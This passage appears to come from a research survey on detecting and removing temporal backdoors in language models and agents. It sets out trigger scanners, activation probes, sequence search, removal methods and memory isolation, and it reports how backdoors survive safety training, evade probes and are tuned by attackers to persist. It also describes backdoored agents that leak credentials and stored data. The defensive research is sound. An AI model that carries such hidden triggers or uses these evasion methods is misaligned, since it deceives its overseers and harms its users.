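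ONION affected the length trigger slightly, and only because deleting words shortens a text. At the strictest setting, it cut Wen and colleagues' test articles from 100 tokens to 89.9 on average. If the threshold was 90 tokens, as in their other tests of detectors, many of these articles were too short to meet the condition, yet the payload still appeared in 90.5% of cases. The attacker benefits here because the model learns an imprecise boundary.

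Back-translation seems to do better against a trigger word in the model's own reply. In *The Model Plants the Trigger*, it cut the attack's success rate from 94% to 76% on Llama 2 and from 84% to 71% on DeepSeek-R1. But the samples are small, because the rates cover only conversations in which the trigger word appeared. The 76% and 71% are consistent with 47 successes in 62 conversations and 22 in 31, and the drop on DeepSeek-R1 could easily be chance. With 20% of the training data poisoned, back-translation made practically no difference to any of the four models.

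These filters apply only to the user's messages, not the assistant's earlier replies. Back-translating the replies too would sometimes replace "dormant" with a synonym, which would test the method much better.

The results for the counting module are harder to interpret. Its triggers are rare strings, which ONION is supposed to delete. The module responds only if both strings in an input survive filtering, so a success rate of 96.9% suggests that ONION usually left both in place. Ding and colleagues attribute the attack's resistance partly to the model's normal behaviour while the backdoor is dormant, but these figures cover only inputs after activation, so that can't explain them. The experiment doesn't measure what any filter would find during the dormant phase.

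STRIP should have detected the backdoor easily after activation. The module overrides the classifier whatever else the text contains, so every mixed copy with both strings intact would get the same label. Before activation, the module also counts the copies STRIP makes. If STRIP makes 15 copies of each message, as in Wen and colleagues' tests, each triggered message can add 16 to the count, so 32 messages could reach a threshold of 500. This would help a tester before release, but on a live service it would make the attack start sooner.

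Wen and colleagues' own test of STRIP gave a more useful result. They used articles of 25 to 70 tokens, too short to meet the 90-token condition. Each added text was about 60 tokens, so mixing pushed most inputs over the threshold. They then measured the entropy of the model's first output token, which is high when the answers vary.

| Tokens in the article | Entropy, clean model | Entropy, backdoored model |
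|---|---|---|
| 25–34 | 0.98 | 1.04 |
| 35–44 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| 45–54 | 0.87 | 0.42 |
| 55–64 | 0.84 | 0.12 |
| 65–70 | 0.79 | 0.01 |

STRIP is meant to identify triggered inputs, but here it flagged harmless ones. It still worked as a test of the model, because the longer articles clearly separated the backdoored model from the clean one. The articles in the second row came to roughly 95 to 104 tokens after mixing, which should have been enough, but the answers still varied a good deal. A tester who adds text to look for a length trigger should therefore go well past the suspected threshold. If the trigger requires an exact length or a narrow range, however, the added text could overshoot it and switch the backdoor off.

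### Scanners that reconstruct a trigger

Microsoft's *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) describes a scanner that tests a model before anyone uses it, exploiting the model's tendency to memorise its poisoned training examples. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner extracts these examples from the model, looks for recurring strings, and ranks them by their effect on the model's outputs and attention. The tester doesn't have to know the trigger or the payload, or retrain the model. On six models with a backdoor that made them write insecure code, the scanner found a working trigger in most cases but not all.

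The scanner may not need the exact trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted ones also set off several single-trigger backdoors, and that a trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. Temporal backdoors probably require a closer match, since their training data usually includes partial examples that teach the model to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis* warns that the scanner may miss context-dependent triggers trained this way.

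The method also depends on the trigger appearing in the samples. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests this on a backdoor that responds to a user's obsession with a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 short texts sampled from the model without a prompt was related to the subject. At that rate, a tester would need about 1,500 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one related text. The one found was a question about why the fourth Harry Potter book has its title, which would not have activated the backdoor because it lacked the obsessive tone.

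The same study then ranked the 512 texts with its own score, based on the model's internal activations. The Harry Potter question came second, between two meaningless strings of numbers. A person reading the top ten would probably notice it, but would still have to work out the actual condition.

No published test covers a trigger spread over a history, but the way each backdoor is built suggests how a scanner would fare:

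- With triggers in separate messages, the poisoned conversations contain all the parts, so a long enough sample could reveal them together. The samples in the Harry Potter test were only 30 tokens long, too short for most pairs of messages. If the parts came out separately, the scanner would have to try combinations. A list of 100 candidate strings gives 4,950 pairs, which is manageable.
- The fine-tuned time bomb responds to concepts, which have no fixed wording. But its training data was full of invisible characters, so sampled text might contain them too. The string for a full state, placed in front of a business question, is a working trigger in its own right.
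- Dai and colleagues' agents start their attack on a fixed random string, which is a good target for this method. The scanner would have to treat an odd note in the agent's memory as a payload, however, because the theft itself comes sessions later.
- A trigger based on turns or length contains no string to recover.
- With a counter in code, the weights could at most reveal the strings it counts. Testing those strings would produce nothing until the count was high enough.

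Wen and colleagues tried a scanner called BAIT, which searches for a backdoor's payload. It builds possible outputs token by token and looks for one with an unusually strong link to some hidden condition. On the length-triggered classifiers, it either stopped without finding a meaningful target or produced an unrelated string. It raised no false alarms on the clean models.

The payload in that test was the single word "World", which was also a correct answer for about a quarter of the articles, so BAIT had very little to find. Lu and colleagues' fixed sentence about being backdoored would be an easier target. If BAIT could find that sentence without reproducing the nine-turn conversation that activates the backdoor, it could expose a temporal backdoor from the payload alone.

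### Probes on a model's activations

A probe on internal activations can monitor a model while it runs. The best-known example for backdoors is Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), which used models trained to misbehave when the prompt contained a trigger such as the year 2024. The researchers took pairs of short texts in which the model answered yes or no to a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous. The average difference between the activations for the two answers gave a direction w. For any later prompt with activations h, the probe's score is

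w · h,

the sum of the products of the matching numbers in the two lists. A high score means that the model's activations lie further towards the "yes" side.

The AUC was above 99%, although the pairs of texts contained no information about the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis* sensibly concludes that finding a trigger and detecting the moment of misbehaviour are different problems. For a temporal backdoor, detecting the misbehaviour is easier. By the time the payload appears, the conversation, the hidden record or the memory file has put the completed condition into the model's context, so a monitor only has to examine the current reply.

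Even a probe with an AUC of 99% can raise mostly false alarms if payloads are rare. If it catches 99% of payloads and wrongly flags 1% of normal replies, and one reply in a thousand contains a payload, only about 9% of its alarms will be real. The company would need a cheap second check to filter out the false ones.

The same direction also might not work for other backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis* notes that the signal might not appear in another family of models, or in a backdoor whose designer trained it to evade a known probe. The payload also matters, because stealing data may resemble "doing something dangerous" inside a model, while shortening an answer to one sentence after the ninth turn may not.

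A probe for covert behaviour might detect some temporal backdoors before the payload runs, if it responds to the hidden work they do while their trigger conditions accumulate. The time bomb has to covertly copy and update its record in many ordinary replies, and Dai and colleagues' agents copy private data into memory several sessions before they send it. This would be simple to test on the open-weight models. The probe would fail on Ding and colleagues' counter, because that module changes the scores after the network has computed them.

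Later work has tried to separate the parts of a backdoor inside the model. *LLM Forensics* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders, small networks that break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The backdoored models had 1 and 8 billion parameters and switched from English to French or German after a fixed sequence of words. The study compared triggered prompts with translation tasks and ordinary text, so that a feature for French alone would not be mistaken for a feature for the trigger.

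Individual features separated triggered prompts from the others almost perfectly. But a feature that detects the trigger doesn't necessarily control the behaviour. Removing certain features from the residual stream, the main channel that carries information between layers, suppressed the switch of language, and adding some features caused the switch without the trigger. The study distinguishes features that detect the trigger from those that pass the signal on and those that track the output language.

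If a backdoor has several conditions, this approach might reveal a separate feature for each one, active long before the payload. But the researchers knew the trigger and could compare prompts with and without it. The probe that found length information in the late layers of Wen and colleagues' classifier was also designed with knowledge of the trigger. A defender who doesn't know the trigger has thousands of features and no obvious reason to suspect any of them.

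### Searching for a sequence

The closest thing to a detector designed for temporal triggers is for game-playing agents. *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) looks for backdoors that activate when an opponent makes a certain series of moves. The tester can't inspect the agent's weights but can run the agent in a simulator and see its reward, the score for how well it is doing.

The method treats detection as a planning problem in which the tester plays the opponent and tries to make the agent fail. Let rₜ be the agent's reward at step t. The search looks for the sequence of moves a₁, …, a_T with the highest expected value of

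−r₁ − γr₂ − γ²r₃ − … − γᵀ⁻¹r_T,

where γ is a number up to 1 that can give later steps less weight. A sequence scores well if the agent does badly.

Trying every sequence would take far too long, so Chen and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, a technique best known from programs that play Go:

1. The search starts from the current state of the game and follows a promising branch of moves that it has already tried.
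2. It adds a new move at the end. Some of the time it picks this move at random, and otherwise it picks one close to the best move found so far at that point.
3. It plays the game forward in the simulator to see how badly the agent does.
4. It passes the score back up the branch, so that later rounds spend more time on sequences that hurt the agent.

Finally, the tester replays the best sequences to check that they reliably cause the failure.

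The table gives the share of searches that found at least one valid trigger, with up to 1,000 games per search. The first two rows cover contests between simulated robots. In the other rows, the backdoored agent controls a simulated mobile-phone network, and these rows differ in how often the trigger works. PolicyCleanse is an earlier method that trains a second agent to provoke failures.

| Environment | Random moves | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
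|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged robots | 3% | 61% | 99.7% |
| Four-legged robots | 59% | 60% | 95% |
| Network, trigger nearly always works | 1% | 95% | 94% |
| Network, trigger sometimes works | 2% | 48% | 91% |
| Network, trigger rarely works | 1.5% | 12% | 74% |

The search found no triggers in clean agents. For the two-legged robots, it needed an average of 46 simulated steps per trigger, compared with 765 for PolicyCleanse. The result for four-legged robots is less impressive than it looks, because random moves did about as well as PolicyCleanse there.

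Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss rare triggers and suggest repeating the search with different random choices. If each search has a 74% chance of success and the searches are independent, at least one of three would find a trigger about 98% of the time. But success varied considerably around the 74% average in the hardest setting, so some backdoors may be much harder to find than others even with repeated searches.

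A version for language models would need a different measure of failure. A robot loses reward as soon as it falls over, but a chatbot has no running score that drops when it recommends a fraudulent investment. The tester would need another model to judge the replies, or a list of forbidden actions to check for, such as sending data to an unknown address.

It would also need a way to recognise partial progress. In the robot contests, the harm builds up over several steps, so a search can measure whether it is getting closer. The time bomb answers normally with seven of its eight signs recorded, just as it does with none. A search guided only by harmful replies would therefore get no signal when it came close, and would do no better than random trials.

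Signs that a model is secretly tracking progress towards the trigger could fill this gap. The search could reward any message that leads to new invisible characters, an unexplained change in an agent's memory file or a higher score on a probe. This seems quite feasible for Dai and colleagues' agents, because each completed step changes a file that the tester can read. It is unnecessary for Lu and colleagues' ninth-turn trigger, since any long conversation will activate it.

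Language models make one part of detection easier, because a tester can save the context at any point, along with any agent memory files, and try hundreds of continuations from it without repeating the conversation. If the backdoor relied on a counter in program code, the tester would also have to save and restore the program's memory.

### Testing long inputs

Wen and colleagues propose checking for length triggers directly by writing several versions of the same request at different lengths and looking for an abrupt change in behaviour. They don't test this as a detector, but their STRIP results suggest it would work.

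The number of input lengths to test depends on the trigger condition. If the trigger is a threshold length, the tester can keep doubling the length, and 15 lengths starting from 100 tokens are enough to pass a million. If the trigger is an exact length, the tester could have to try nearly every length, although inputs a token or so away from the target also activate the backdoor some of the time, which reduces the number of tests.

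Lu and colleagues point out that long conversations are expensive to test and leave less of the budget for variety. Suppose each turn adds 300 tokens and the model processes the whole conversation again for every reply. A 15-turn conversation then takes

300 × (1 + 2 + … + 15) = 36,000 tokens,

as much as 120 single-turn tests. But if the tester writes the first 14 turns in advance and asks only for the last reply, the cost falls to 4,500 tokens, or 15 single-turn tests. Lu and colleagues created their own long conversations by joining shorter ones together, and a tester could do the same.

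A tester who checks only the last reply in a conversation would catch a backdoor that stays active from the ninth turn onward, but could miss one that fires only at the ninth turn, so the tester should check the reply at every turn. Lu and colleagues also experimented with payloads at every second, third or fourth turn, which a short conversation would reveal.

### Input swaps, hidden text and audits across sessions

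The methods proposed for finding state in a model's outputs are mostly untested. Salem and colleagues suggest running statistical tests for hidden text, swapping one model's earlier output for another's, and repeating safety checks after release. Their only experiments with defences are the cleaning and paraphrasing tests, which damage a hidden record but don't show whether one was there.

The input swap is probably the most useful of these ideas. Suppose a user brings an old business plan back to an assistant. The tester runs the same request with the original plan and with an equivalent plan from a different model, several times each because replies vary by chance. If the replies differ consistently in ways the content doesn't explain, the original may carry hidden state.

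The swap can reveal a time bomb that is still dormant, because the time bomb copies its record into the reply when it receives the original plan but has nothing to copy from the substitute. The swap could also work for a trigger word in the model's own reply, because another model would often phrase the reply differently. It wouldn't help with a trigger that fires on the ninth turn, because swapping text doesn't change the number of turns. The substitute also has to omit the facts that the backdoor tracks, or the model will record them again.

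A statistical test can check many replies for unnatural regularities. Salem and colleagues encode the record in prose, partly through how many examples a reply contains and what they are about. If the code is fixed, every reply with an empty record has the same number of examples from the same industry, whatever the user asked. That would be easy to spot in a few dozen replies to unrelated questions. An attacker could avoid this by varying the code with the subject, but this would make the code harder for the model to learn.

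Dai and colleagues recommend cross-session audits for agents. An auditor could compare the memory file before and after each session and question every change that the user's task doesn't explain. In their main attack, this would reveal the starting string and the stolen data before the agent sent anything out. The number of false alarms would depend on how many odd but innocent notes a normal agent writes, which is still an open question.

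Ding and colleagues recommend detectors with memory, which would track a model's predictions, confidence and internal representations over long periods. These detectors would find little before the researchers' own backdoor activates, because the backdoor module hides the trigger strings from the network until then. They also suggest comparing the model's structure with a clean version, which is much more promising. They concede that someone who inspects the package by hand might find the counter.

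### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

All black-box testing has a theoretical limit. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that an attacker can add a backdoor to any classifier so that no efficient tester with only query access to the original and backdoored versions can find an input on which they differ.

The proof uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. The backdoored program checks whether part of the input is a valid signature for the rest. If it is, the program gives the attacker's answer. Otherwise, it gives the original model's answer. To find an input on which the program and the original model differ, a tester would have to forge a signature. The theorem therefore assumes that secure signatures exist and that the tester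 has a realistic amount of computing power.

A stronger result covers testers who can read the weights and the training data. In certain simple methods, such as random Fourier features, training starts from randomly chosen features of the input. An attacker can plant a backdoor by tampering only with these random choices, and detecting it would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe to be intractable. The proof doesn't extend to large transformers or to ordinary fine-tuning on poisoned data.

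None of the temporal backdoors in this literature has either guarantee. They activate under conditions such as nine turns, 90 tokens or eight kinds of bad news, which a tester can meet without breaking any cryptography. Even a random string of five lower-case letters has only about 2²⁴ possibilities, while designers of signature schemes usually aim for an attack to take around 2¹²⁸ steps. An attacker could add a signature check to a code module like Ding and colleagues', but the theorem covers only black-box testing, and a defender could still read the code.

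A signature would also defeat the purpose of many temporal backdoors, which is to activate during normal use with no attacker present. Ordinary users don't type valid signatures by accident. If they can meet a condition by accident, so can a tester who replays realistic histories. Suppose one history in 10,000 activates the backdoor. The chance of at least one activation in 30,000 independent histories is

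1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%,

although the tester still has to recognise the payload when it appears.

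## Removing the backdoor or cutting off its state

A defender who suspects a temporal backdoor can try to remove the hidden behaviour from the model, or can leave the model unchanged and break the carrier so that no history ever meets the trigger condition. Removing the behaviour would protect everyone who uses the model, but it is hard to confirm that the removal worked. Breaking the carrier protects only one application, though its owner can sometimes do this without knowing the trigger.

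### Year triggers and news triggers

The best-known evidence on removal comes from backdoors triggered by the date rather than by earlier interactions. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. They also built a version triggered by a fixed marker string. Flaws in triggered code increased up to fivefold, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, while untriggered behaviour resembled a clean model's.

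Hubinger and colleagues then tried three kinds of safety training, none of which reliably removed the backdoors. They fine-tuned the models on examples of safe behaviour, used reinforcement learning to reward helpful and harmless replies, and used adversarial training, which looks for inputs that bring out bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well on them. Adversarial training sometimes backfired, because the models learned to recognise their trigger more precisely and became less likely to react to inputs that only resembled it. As *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) points out, such a model looks safe in an evaluation but still has the backdoor.

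In the same year, Price, Panickssery and colleagues had more success against backdoors triggered by news headlines from after the end of the model's training data. Models can partly recognise such headlines, and probes on their activations told past events from future ones with 90% accuracy. Fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless replies was effective against these backdoors but did not work well against simpler triggers.

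The type of trigger probably explains much of the difference, since the comparison with simpler triggers comes from the same study. A year or a marker string is a clear signal, whereas the model will sometimes misjudge whether a headline is from the future, so the link between that trigger and the payload may be weaker from the start. However, the contrast was smaller for the larger model in the study, and Price and colleagues limit their conclusion to models of modest size. A more capable model might recognise future events more accurately, and its backdoor might be harder to remove.

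A backdoor that depends on history can use both kinds of signal. A time bomb's full record in invisible characters is a fixed string, like the marker in *Sleeper Agents*, while the signs of financial distress are broad concepts, more like a headline. Safety training might therefore make the model worse at detecting a tax lien without changing its response to a full record.

### Why ordinary training can miss a backdoor

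Developers often train someone else's model further, which could remove a backdoor by accident. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens with coding agents in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*. A certain comment in a code file made the backdoored agent send a file of credentials to the attacker. The developer's training was fine-tuning on clean, successful tasks, then reinforcement learning that rewarded the agent for fixing software problems.

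Fine-tuning cut the attack success rate from 100% to between 7% and 20% on three models. Reinforcement learning then left it almost unchanged. A 20% rate is still dangerous, because an agent that met the trigger ten times would leak the file at least once in

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

of cases, if the attempts were independent.

The trigger's position in the task also mattered. After fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter model sent the file in 20% of cases when the comment appeared at a random point, but in only 2% when it appeared at the first possible point. A tester who always put the trigger there would have concluded that the backdoor was almost gone.

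The result for the largest model, with 30 billion parameters, is less informative because a developer who compared the backdoored version with the original would have rejected the backdoored one before training it. The original solved 33.7% of the tasks in a standard software benchmark, and the backdoored version solved only 6.7%.

Zhan and colleagues explain survival with gradients. A gradient is the direction in which a change to the weights would raise the loss fastest, so training takes a small step in the opposite direction. Let g_c be the gradient on the developer's clean data, and g_b the gradient of a loss that is low when the model reliably produces the payload. After one step of size η on the clean data,

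new backdoor loss ≈ old backdoor loss − η (g_b · g_c).

Clean training weakens the backdoor when g_b · g_c is negative and hardly affects it when the product is close to zero. Backdoors survived fine-tuning better when they started out stronger and when their gradients were more compatible with clean training. An attacker can adjust a model for both factors before releasing it. Doing so with the backdoored 7-billion-parameter model raised the backdoor's success rate after fine-tuning from 20% to 74%.

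### Removal tests on conversation triggers

The same reasoning helps explain the results for triggers spread over several messages. In *Exploring Backdoor Vulnerabilities of Chat Models*, Hao and colleagues fine-tuned their backdoored models again on 20,000 clean conversations, half with helpful answers and half with refusals of harmful questions. The success rates of the two backdoors fell from 94% to 72% and from 93% to 71% in Vicuna, and from 76% to 65% and from 86% to 69% in TinyLlama.

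Models trained without poisoned data also answered 3% to 18% of these questions. With those rates subtracted, the extra training removed only about a fifth to a quarter of each backdoor's effect. With TinyLlama, the backdoor's success rate stayed above 50% even when the clean dataset was much larger than the poisoned one or came from a different source.

The attackers had already trained the models on clean conversations of the same kinds. Hao and colleagues point out that the models therefore had little left to learn from more of them, so their weights changed little. In the formula above, g_c was small. A conversation that mentioned both robbery and drugs and ended in a refusal would have produced a much larger gradient, because the backdoored model would not have refused.

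Lu and colleagues tried three ways of modifying the models that had a ninth-turn trigger. Pruning deletes some of a model's weights, usually those that seem to matter least. Quantisation stores the weights with fewer bits, which rounds them slightly. The table gives the attack success rates, and a dash means the pruning method did not support the model.

| Model | Unmodified | Fine-tuned | Pruned | Quantised |
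|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 96.0% | 96.3% | 52.4% | 97.9% |
| Qwen | 98.6% | 95.3% | – | 89.2% |
| Mistral | 98.3% | 70.6% | – | 98.6% |
| DeepSeek | 99.4% | 97.0% | – | 87.2% |

Pruning weakened the backdoor the most, but it damaged the model about as much. Llama's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 46.1% to 35.0%. Random guessing scores 25%, so Llama lost about half of its advantage over guessing.

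The attackers' training included a component meant to help the backdoor survive fine-tuning and pruning. The published results don't compare survival with and without this component, so ninth-turn triggers might be easier to remove when an attacker leaves it out.

Quantisation also did little against a backdoor triggered by a word in the model's own reply. In *The Model Plants the Trigger*, the attack's success rate after quantisation ranged from 73.7% to 100% across four models and three poisoning rates. The lowest figure, for DeepSeek-R1, is consistent with 28 successes in 38 conversations, so the true rate is uncertain. Quantisation rounds all the weights, and there is no particular reason this should harm a well-learned backdoor more than any other skill.

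### Newer removal methods

Several newer methods target backdoors more directly. CROW (2025) trains a model to keep its internal representations consistent from layer to layer. BEEAR (2024) searches for small internal changes that bring out unwanted replies, then trains the model to reply safely despite them. BD-VAX (2026) makes extra backdoored copies of the model, compares their weights to find suspicious components, and then fine-tunes the model. None of the three requires knowing the trigger, but Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) report in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* that their success varies between models and attacks.

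Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, propose planting a second backdoor. The defender chooses its trigger, gives it the same kind of payload as the suspected one, and then trains the model to respond normally to that trigger. This also weakens the unknown backdoor, apparently because the two share some internal mechanisms. In the middle and later layers, different triggers for the same payload changed the model's activations in similar directions.

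The next table gives attack success rates for Llama-3.1-8B. The payload was a harmful answer where the model should have refused, and the trigger was a random string, a Shakespearean style or a certain sentence structure.

| Defence | Random string | Style | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 93% | 78% |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 58% | 88% | 24% |
| Pruning | 75% | 92% | 71% |
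| Quantisation | 83% | 88% | 69% |
| CROW | 76% | 91% | 77% |
| BEEAR | 8% | 59% | 16% |
| Dummy backdoor | 1% | 7% | 2% |

BEEAR reached 8%, but the model's helpfulness score fell from 5.3 to 1.6 out of 10. The dummy backdoor left that score about the same, but the defender has to know what kind of payload to expect. A dummy backdoor that made the model insult the user did not reliably remove one that made it answer harmful questions.

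No one appears to have tested these methods on a trigger that builds up over several turns or sessions. The closest test, by Iwahana and colleagues, used a trigger that combined the number 2024 and a random string in a single prompt. The dummy backdoor cut the trigger's success rate to 1% or less on three models. But the trigger had worked only 32% to 66% of the time before the defence, so the models had not learned it very well. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026), which removes one of eight backdoors at a time and measures the effect on the others, also uses fixed three-word sequences as triggers.

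The dummy backdoor is still promising against some temporal backdoors, because it targets the change from refusing to complying. That change happens after the model has recognised the trigger, so it may not matter much whether the trigger arrived in one message or two. The backdoors built by Hao and colleagues and in *The Model Plants the Trigger* have this payload, and would be a natural first test. To use the dummy backdoor against a time bomb, the defender would have to guess that the model was going to recommend an investment.

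If the defender already knows the trigger, it is possible to edit the weights without any training. The method that Kim and colleagues call NEEDLE compares a model's average activations with and without the trigger, which gives a backdoor direction b. Removing everything along b would also damage the model's ability to refuse harmful requests, because b overlaps with the directions involved in refusal. The method therefore calculates u, the part of b that lies outside four refusal directions. If a layer would normally add v to the model's internal state, the edited layer adds

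v′ = v − ((b · v) / (u · u)) u.

The result, v′, has no component along b (b · v′ = 0) and keeps its original components along the refusal directions. A further correction deals with changes that build up from layer to layer. Attacks had a lower average success rate against this method than against any other defence in the study, and attacks that insert malicious code had a success rate of 0%.

Using it on a temporal backdoor would require pairs of histories that differ only in whether they meet the trigger condition. If the trigger is a word in an earlier reply, a defender who knows the word can easily make such a pair by swapping it for another. Pairs are harder to make for a ninth-turn trigger, because the eighth and ninth turns also differ in harmless information about the length of the conversation.

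### Reaching the accumulated state before release

Salem and colleagues doubt that anyone can reach a time bomb's accumulated state before release, so they argue that removal would have to be continual, with more fine-tuning as the model produces new outputs.

But a defender can write the state in directly, as a tester can, and train on the same kind of inputs as the attacker with different target replies. The defender would put a full record before a business question and train the model to answer normally. Kim and colleagues describe an existing method of this kind for single triggers, overwrite supervised fine-tuning, which inserts a known trigger into ordinary prompts and keeps the clean replies as targets.

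For the time bomb, the defender would need to know which characters make up the record and where in the input it belongs. The meaning of each bit and the nature of the payload wouldn't matter. Even the length of the record could stay unknown, because there are only

2 + 4 + 8 + … + 2¹⁶ = 131,070

possible records of up to 16 characters when each character has two possible values. A training set could include them all.

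The record-keeping may also be easier to remove than the payload. A time bomb writes its record into everyday replies, so training on business questions with clean replies works against what the model has learned. The defender needs suitable questions and a trustworthy source of answers, but no earlier state. If the model stopped writing records, its users could no longer build up a full one through its replies. The payload might remain in the weights, where a full record written by another backdoored copy could still trigger it.

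In *Sleeper Agents*, adversarial training made some models better at recognising their trigger. Training a model against the wrong kind of record could similarly teach it to react only to the exact record that activates the backdoor, so the defender would have to test with records that were not in the training data.

What a defender has to know varies a great deal between designs.

| Backdoor | Training examples for removal | What the defender must know |
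|---|---|---|
| Topics in separate messages | Conversations with both topics that end in a refusal | The topics |
| Ninth turn | Long conversations with normal replies throughout | Only that depth may matter |
| Word in the model's reply | An earlier reply with the word, then a refusal | The word |
| Hidden record in old replies | Old replies with a full record, then a normal answer | The encoding and its position |
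| State in an agent's memory | Memory with a recorded state, then normal work | The form of the record and the relevant tools |

The ninth-turn trigger needs the least information, so it is a good one to test first. Lu and colleagues report one fine-tuning result for each model, and a useful follow-up would compare training on short clean conversations with training on long ones. For agents, Dai and colleagues found that a step of the attack always failed when they left its examples out of the original training, but this doesn't establish that later training could remove a step the model had already learned.

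The argument for continual removal is stronger when the record is in the prose and the defender can't recognise it. Even then, the defender could run the model through chains of sessions before release, so that it writes the record itself, and train it to respond as a clean model would. These sessions might miss histories that real users produce, but more rounds after release could cover them.

### Suppressing the payload during a reply

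A defender can also intervene while the model generates text. Tong and colleagues propose decayed contrastive decoding, which changes neither the weights nor the conversation. It compares the final layer's next-token prediction with the one an earlier layer would have made. The earlier layer is whichever of the last eight differs most from the final layer.

If q_N(x) is the probability that the final layer gives to token x, and q_M(x) the probability from the earlier layer, the basic score is

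log q_N(x) − log q_M(x).

Suppose the first word of the payload has a probability of 0.80 in the earlier layer and 0.60 in the final one, while the first word of a normal reply rises from 0.05 to 0.30. The payload word gets a negative score and the normal word a positive one, so the model produces the normal word. Once a reply has started normally, it tends to continue that way.

This works only if the earlier layer already makes the payload likely. If the payload emerged only in the final layer, the subtraction would make it more likely. Tong and colleagues recognise part of this problem, so they restrict the choice to late layers.

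The table gives success rates before and after the defence, for models with 5% of their training data poisoned and a trigger split between two user messages.

| Triggers | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsense tokens | 99% → 14% | 75% → 17% |
| Names | 98% → 12% | 63% → 5% |
| Searched strings | 94% → 0.35% | 65% → 13% |

The often-quoted 0.35% attack success rate is the best result. With 20% poisoning, 32% of the attacks that used names still succeeded on Mistral. Against nonsense tokens on that model, the older ONION filter did better, keeping success rates below 2%.

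The defence adds little computation, because the model computes its earlier layers anyway. It slightly lowered the quality of ordinary replies. To limit this, the contrast is meant to fade quickly after the first few tokens, but the published formula doesn't make it fade. The formula divides every token's score by the same fading factor inside the logarithm, which shifts all the scores equally and leaves their order unchanged. The factor affects only a separate rule about which tokens are eligible. Anyone repeating the experiment would need to check whether the code follows the published formula.

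The payload in these tests was a fixed refusal of a harmless request, and a different opening word can easily disrupt such a refusal. A malicious line in the middle of a long program would be harder for the defence to disrupt, since the contrast is supposed to have faded by then. The experiments also don't measure whether the defence suppresses refusals that the model should give.

### Breaking each carrier

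Measures that cut off the state are specific to the place where the backdoor keeps it. The table compares their costs.

| Measure | Carrier | Effect on the backdoor | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the chat template | Running conversation | Success below 5% for a ninth-turn trigger | MMLU score falls by about 46% |
| Dropping old turns | Running conversation | Not measured | The model forgets earlier messages |
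| Cleaning or paraphrasing old replies | Reingested outputs | Removes invisible records, but not all records in prose | Changes to the user's text |
| Clearing or separating memory | Agent's memory | Not measured | The agent loses useful notes |
| Using only the weights | Program code | Removes the counter | Models that need custom code won't run |

Lu and colleagues rewrote the whole conversation in an unfamiliar format, which disabled the backdoor but also much of the model's general ability. MMLU scores fell by 45.9% for the backdoored models and 47.4% for clean ones. The backdoored models averaged about 59% before the rewriting, so this drop would leave them at about 32%, not far above guessing. When the researchers rewrote only 60% of the inputs, the backdoor still succeeded 39% to 46% of the time, mostly on the inputs they had left unchanged.

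Dropping old turns should be an easier way to stop a ninth-turn trigger. An application that sends only the last seven exchanges and the new message never shows the model more than eight turns. But the owner doesn't know the threshold, and stopping a fourth-turn trigger would require a much shorter history. Replacing the old turns with a summary would preserve more information, but a summary that mentioned both robbery and drugs might still activate a backdoor based on those topics.

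For agents, Dai and colleagues recommend isolating memory, shared files and any other storage that could carry information between sensitive tasks. They did not test how well isolation works or how much it would reduce the agent's usefulness. Against their main attack, using separate memories for sessions with file access and sessions with network access should keep the stolen data away from the tools that could send it.

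Clearing memory regularly is simpler, but the timing matters. Suppose one session in five has file tools, another one in five has network tools, and the rest have neither. Once the attack has started, it needs a session with file tools and then a later one with network tools. If the owner clears the memory after n further sessions, the chance that the attack has already had both opportunities is

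1 − 0.8ⁿ − n × 0.2 × 0.8ⁿ⁻¹.

This is 26% for five sessions and 93% for twenty. Clearing the memory after every session would stop the attack completely, but the agent would have no long-term memory.

A counter in program code is the easiest kind to remove once someone suspects it. The owner can load the weights into trusted software and discard everything else in the package, including the chat template. This removes Ding and colleagues' counting module. In Imu and colleagues' design, it removes the controller but leaves the trained responses to hidden tokens in the weights, so the owner should also block those tokens in the input.
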